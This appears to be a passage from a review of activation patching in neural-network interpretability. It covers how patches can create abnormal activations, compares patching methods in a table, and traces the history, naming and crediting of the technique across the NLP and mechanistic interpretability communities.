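The logit difference can also mislead. If the corrupted run strongly prefers the wrong answer, a patch that merely damages the model will make it less certain, which raises the logit difference towards zero. If the clean run scores 3 and the corrupted run −3, a patch that left the model with no preference between the two answers would score 0 and count as restoring half the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' logits separately, although they still trust the logit difference most. They are more sceptical of using accuracy to explore a network, because it ignores every contribution too small to change the top answer.

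### Activations that no prompt produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* explains geometrically why a patch can combine ordinary values into an abnormal activation. Suppose a network's normal activations have two entries and fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. With enough patches, the same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

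One example in the paper resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. A small network answers A if any of three units is active. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to one of the B inputs changes the answer to A, as intended, but only by activating the third unit.

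For learned directions, the paper also proposes a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to those of real inputs. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The penalty makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tests how well researchers could detect such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off after a patch showed whether the answer depended on them. The distance between a patched activation and normal ones was a poor guide to whether the patch was misleading. On a task with gendered pronouns, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The misleading patches tended to be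 closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

A better test forced neurons in the later layers back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was abnormal.

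Distributed alignment search was especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways were the kind that pushes neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on them.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. No successful whole-activation patch relied on neurons outside their normal range in any model or task, and at most 0.8% of successes with the other standard interventions did. Searches that had to avoid the most important directions were the exception. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of their successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious. But the test detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its normal range, and it covered only feed-forward neurons at the last position. Whole-activation patches between similar prompts are probably the safest choice, though nobody has shown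 that they are free of the problem.

Patches between two different models can be even more misleading. *Represented but misread* (2026) copies activations between a base model and a further-trained version of it. In one case, the trained version's activations lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the trained version itself scored −0.04. This effect was larger than the difference between the models, so it must have come partly from mixing the two.

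### The methods compared

Measuring a component in both directions takes only one more run than measuring it in one, because the clean and corrupted runs are needed anyway. If the scores agree, a researcher can report a single effect with some confidence. If they differ, the sign of the gap shows whether the rest of the network replaces the component or depends on it, at least for that pair of prompts. The methods in the table also differ in what they compare, so a positive result supports a different claim for each:

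| Method | Part replaced | Replacement | Comparison | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesic probing | Directions that predict a property | Zero along those directions | Accuracy after erasure and after removing random directions | The model's predictions depend on those directions, which may also carry related properties |
| Zero or mean ablation | A component's activation | Zero or an average | Output before and after | The model relies on the component, or the replacement disturbs it in some other way |
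| Causal mediation analysis | Neurons or attention heads | Their values under a changed input | Output before and after, with the original input | The component carries part of the effect of the change |
| Noising | A component in a clean run | Its value from a corrupted run | How much of the answer disappears | The model needs the component here, and backups do not fully replace it |
| Causal tracing | A hidden state or a window of outputs in a noised run | Clean values | How much of the answer returns | The activation carries useful information, though its layer need not store the fact |
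| Interchange intervention | The proposed location of a variable | Its value from a source run | The network's answer and the algorithm's prediction | The location plays the variable's role on the inputs tested |
| Distributed alignment search | Learned directions | Their values from a source run | The network's answer and the algorithm's prediction | The directions can control the answer, but normal use needs further evidence |
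| Path patching | What a component sends along chosen connections | The message from a source run | Output before and after | The connections carry information that differs between the prompts |
| Causal scrubbing | Every activation the hypothesis allows | Values from inputs the hypothesis treats as equivalent | Average performance before and after | The hypothesis covers what the performance depends on, but may include idle parts |
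| Attribution patching | Nothing, since gradients estimate the effect | – | Estimated change in output | The component is worth testing with a real patch |

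## Names, citations and credit

Activation patching has no single inventor. Different people were responsible for first copying activations between runs, developing general methods from the operation, naming it and making it popular. The preprints and citations from 2018 to 2023 show fairly clearly who did each of these, except who coined the phrase "activation patching".

### Edits without a second run

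In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues changed an LSTM language model's internal states by moving them along a probe's gradient, and in 2019 Lakretz and colleagues set single LSTM units to zero. Neither group took its replacement values from another input.

In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network in which an encoder compresses a command into one vector of 100 numbers and a decoder turns the vector into a series of actions. For "jump opposite left", the correct output is to turn left twice and then jump. The commands came from SCAN, an artificial dataset, and the network got 98.47% of the test commands right.

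Soulos and colleagues then trained a second model, ROLE, to approximate each encoding $e$ as a sum with one term per word:

$$e \approx W \sum_t f_t \otimes r_t + b$$

Here $f_t$ is a vector for the word and $r_t$ is a vector for its role, which mostly reflects its position in the command. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ convert the sum into a vector of the right size. When the decoder received ROLE's approximations instead of the real encodings, it produced the correct actions 94.83% of the time. The best result with hand-defined roles was 44.00%.

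Because the approximation is a sum, a researcher can replace one word with another by subtracting the old word's term and adding the new word's term in the same role. Soulos and colleagues called this "constituent surgery". In "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", for example, replacing "run" with "look" should change only the last four actions, from "turn left, run, turn left, run" to "turn left, look, turn left, look". A single replacement gave the correct output about 90% of the time. With eight replacements in a row, the output was correct at every step in about 60% of cases. If each replacement failed independently, that rate would be $0.9^8$, or 43%, so the failures were probably concentrated in certain commands.

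Like an interchange intervention, constituent surgery tests a precise prediction, because SCAN's grammar determines what the new output should be. It is an early substitution inside a network, but not yet activation patching. The replacement vector comes from ROLE instead of a second run of the network, and the encoding the researchers edit is also ROLE's approximation. Soulos and colleagues cite Pearl for the causal question and compare the surgery to older work on analogies between word vectors.

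### Two preprints in April 2020

In April 2020, two groups posted studies that copied activations from one run into another. The first version of Vig and colleagues' paper already contains most of their method, including definitions of the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects, and measurements for neurons and attention heads. It covers only GPT-2 and binary gender. Later revisions added experiments on other models and on the pronoun "they".

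Geiger and colleagues changed their paper much more. In the April version, which had a different title, they swapped BERT's vectors between two inputs but called the operation "representation replacement" and "causal interchange". They did not yet describe the algorithm as a causal model, and they did not cite Pearl, Giulianelli and colleagues, or Vig and colleagues. In the revision they cite all three, introduce the term "interchange intervention", and credit Thomas Icard with the insight that simple algorithms can be understood as causal models. Icard then co-authored their 2021 paper.

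Geiger and colleagues and the gender-bias researchers probably arrived at the same operation independently, since the first versions of their papers don't cite each other. Geiger and colleagues cited the gender-bias study in a revision. Someone who reads only that version could conclude that they took the operation from the study, but the citation shows only that they had read it by then.

### From single studies to general methods

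Vig and colleagues presented mediation analysis from the beginning as a general framework, applicable to any property that can be expressed as a function of a model's predictions. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues reviewed the studies that had intervened on a network's internal state. They considered only three to offer a general method: amnesic probing, Vig and colleagues' gender-bias study and their own new paper. They classed the studies by Giulianelli and colleagues and by Soulos and colleagues, along with their own 2020 study, as analyses of particular tasks.

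This classification favours their new paper but is reasonable. In 2020 they acknowledged that interchange interventions lacked a formal grounding. Soulos and colleagues performed surgery only on SCAN commands. When they fitted ROLE to four models of ordinary sentences, an approximation that ignored word order did about as well as ROLE on three of them.

The table lists the main steps up to 2023, dated by the first preprint or post:

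| Date | Researchers | New step |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Giulianelli and colleagues | Correct an LSTM's states with a probe |
| 2019 | Lakretz and colleagues | Set single LSTM units to zero |
| October 2019 | Soulos and colleagues | Exchange words inside an encoding, using fitted vectors |
| April 2020 | Vig and colleagues | Copy neurons and attention weights between runs to measure direct and indirect effects |
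| April 2020 | Geiger and colleagues | Copy BERT's vectors between runs to look for a stored relation |
| 2020 | Elazar and colleagues | Erase a property from BERT and measure the damage |
| 2021 | Geiger and colleagues | Ground interchange interventions in a formal theory of abstraction |
| 2021 | Finlayson and colleagues | Apply mediation analysis to grammatical agreement |
| 2022 | Meng and colleagues | Restore clean states in a run with a noised subject |
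| November 2022 | Wang and colleagues | Patch chosen connections and assemble a circuit |
| 2022 | Redwood Research | Test a whole hypothesis by random replacement |
| 2023 | Nanda | Estimate the effects of patches from gradients |
| 2023 | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Extend path patching to any set of paths |
| 2023 | Conmy and colleagues | Automate the search for circuits |
| 2023 | Zhang and Nanda | Compare ways of corrupting prompts and measuring outputs |

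Several later researchers acknowledged the earlier work where they used it. Meng and colleagues took their indirect effect from Pearl and from Vig and colleagues. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching as a generalisation of how Vig and colleagues had applied mediation analysis to language models. In their introduction, they also cited the 2021 paper on causal abstraction as an example of mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer how networks compute their outputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues related their method to Pearl's path-specific effects.

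The method also spread through researchers who worked on more than one study. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote the gender-bias study, the agreement study and the causal-tracing paper. Sebastian Gehrmann and Stuart Shieber worked on the first two. Tal Linzen, whose 2016 study had made agreement a standard test for neural networks, co-wrote the SCAN study and the agreement study. In circuit research, Arthur Conmy helped write the indirect-object study before leading the work on automated circuit search.

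Causal tracing came out of the same line of research as the gender-bias study, and the two share an author. Circuit researchers learned of the technique partly through that paper. Nanda reports first encountering it there and says the paper heavily inspired attribution patching.

### Where the names came from

Most of the names have a known source. "Causal mediation analysis" comes from statistics, "interchange intervention" from the revised paper by Geiger and colleagues, and "causal tracing" from Meng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues present "path patching" as their own term.

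The origin of "activation patching" is less clear. Wang and colleagues included the phrase in a list of techniques in the introduction to their November 2022 paper, but did not define it there. Authors usually leave a term undefined when they expect readers to know it, so the phrase was probably already in use, perhaps in conversation or informal posts. Nanda, who did much to spread it, wrote in 2023 that he was not sure where either "activation patching" or "causal tracing" came from.

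In the same post, Nanda treated the two terms as roughly interchangeable. *How to Think About Activation Patching*, an excerpt from that post, recommends a narrower usage in which "activation patching" covers both directions, "causal tracing" means denoising, and "resample ablation" means noising. Nanda admits that the post does not follow this usage consistently.

Zhang and Nanda give "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda add "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis". *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treat several of these terms as synonyms. By contrast, *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes interchange interventions and activation patching as closely related, and notes that patching need not assume a complete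 causal model of what the network computes.

"Interchange intervention" and "patching" are worth keeping distinct, because an interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm and patching alone does not. "Causal mediation analysis" also differs from patching, which edits a network, because it is a way of dividing up an effect. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) express the relation well in *PatchLens*, writing that activation patching "applies causal mediation analysis".

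Researchers continue to coin new names for patching methods. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) studies robot controllers in which a vision-language model passes information to a separate network that chooses movements. The paper uses "interface patching", which replaces the information that selected blocks of the second network receive without changing the vision-language model's computation. This closely resembles path patching because it changes a signal for only some of its receivers.

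### Whom later papers credit

Nanda's attributions changed within about a year. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability research on language models, note that Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to the causal-tracing paper. In a footnote, they correct this and name Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020, as the first to apply the technique to neural networks.

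Nanda's 2023 post on attribution patching describes the gender-bias study as the earliest work of this kind that Nanda had seen, and notes its debt to Pearl. The post gets the experiment slightly wrong, contrasting the "nurse" prompt with a "doctor" prompt instead of a "man" prompt. Zhang and Nanda also cite the gender-bias study for the technique. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a much longer list of work, including the SCAN study, both early papers by Geiger and colleagues, and the agreement study.

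Recent papers still differ:

- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), another study of robot controllers, cites only Meng and colleagues when it introduces activation patching.
- *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* cites Meng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues.
- *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) cites both of these as well as the two studies from April 2020. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* cites the same four and Zhang and Nanda.
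- *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* cites Vig and colleagues, two papers by Geiger and colleagues, and the two methodological papers that Nanda co-wrote.

Citing only Meng and colleagues is partly defensible in the first case, because *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* restores clean activations in a corrupted run, as causal tracing does. But its two inputs "differ in a targeted way", like the prompts in the gender-bias study, whereas causal tracing normally adds random noise. A reader who follows the citation will find the restoration step but miss the earlier study that compared matched prompts.

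Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023 and gave much of the credit to Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, colleagues at Anthropic, where the project began. *Agentic Large Language Models* instead cites a 2024 paper by Syed and colleagues, who had extended the approximation to connections between components. In both cases, credit for the original operation went to a later paper that built on it and that readers found useful.

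The general theories also lead to different accounts of the field. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues complain that most studies lack shared theoretical foundations, and they propose causal mediation analysis as the common basis. Geiger and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on causal abstraction, describe mediation analysis as one case of abstraction. Each group starts from the tradition it had worked in. Mueller, for example, had earlier extended the agreement study to other languages. The two accounts are mathematically compatible, but neither establishes who did what first, because a theory can cover methods that other people invented.

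### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how researchers could use the same technique without knowing each other's literature. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016, founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and had a separate interpretability track at their main conference by 2020.

Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. The study of circuits was a new direction in computer vision, but when the researchers turned to language models in 2021, others were already studying the neurons, attention heads and internal representations of these models.

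The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Many of the researchers entered the field from outside NLP, and often from outside machine learning, because they believed advanced AI might threaten human survival. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know the other community existed, and popular guides for newcomers often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

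Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to the two communities by the lead authors' background and professional connections rather than by method. This makes sense for a history of communities, but readers can infer little about a paper's technique from its label. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Nanda's guide counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but excluded the causal-tracing paper it credited with the technique.

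### How much was new?

Critics have accused the newer community of reinventing existing methods, and the history of activation patching partly supports this. The technique was at least two years old when the indirect-object study appeared, and researchers had already used it on neurons, attention heads and whole vectors. Students would not have learned about this earlier work from the 2022 guide to patching.

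The complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are weaker evidence about activation patching, because none of them was about that method. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov criticised a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations for ignoring about five years of related work. Yoav Artzi's complaint was about distributional semantics, the study of meaning through patterns of word use, and Tim Davidson's was about the geometry of representations. Wang and colleagues openly built on the gender-bias study, so "renamed" describes some later citations better than the research itself.

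Circuit researchers also contributed a good deal. Vig and colleagues only suggested studying path-specific effects. Wang and colleagues worked out how to measure them between particular heads in a model with 144 heads and used the results to reconstruct most of a mechanism, which is a greater achievement than having the idea. Saphra and Wiegreffe likewise see moving from individual heads to interactions between them as an advance on earlier NLP research, although they are writing about induction heads.

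Software helped the technique spread. Vig and colleagues published code for their own experiments, and Nanda built TransformerLens, a general library that makes it easy to store and replace a model's activations. Lincroft and colleagues have since built PatchLens, a browser tool that lets users drag an activation from one prompt onto another. In their trial with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer, an existing teaching tool. The trial did not establish whether either tool taught people more.

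Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic interpretability community with the whole field's new popularity, which also brought money and students. This seems right for interpretability in general, but Meng and colleagues should share the credit for patching's popularity. Their paper introduced Nanda to the technique and is still often cited for it.

Both communities relied on older ideas about causes. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a part of the brain does from the abilities that people or animals lose after damage to it, and setting an LSTM unit to zero follows the same reasoning. But a lesion only removes something. The idea of inserting a value from another condition comes from Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001), and Vig and colleagues describe their main contribution as an adaptation of Pearl's analysis. The NLP researchers added a subject, the neural network, on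 which they could carry out the experiment.
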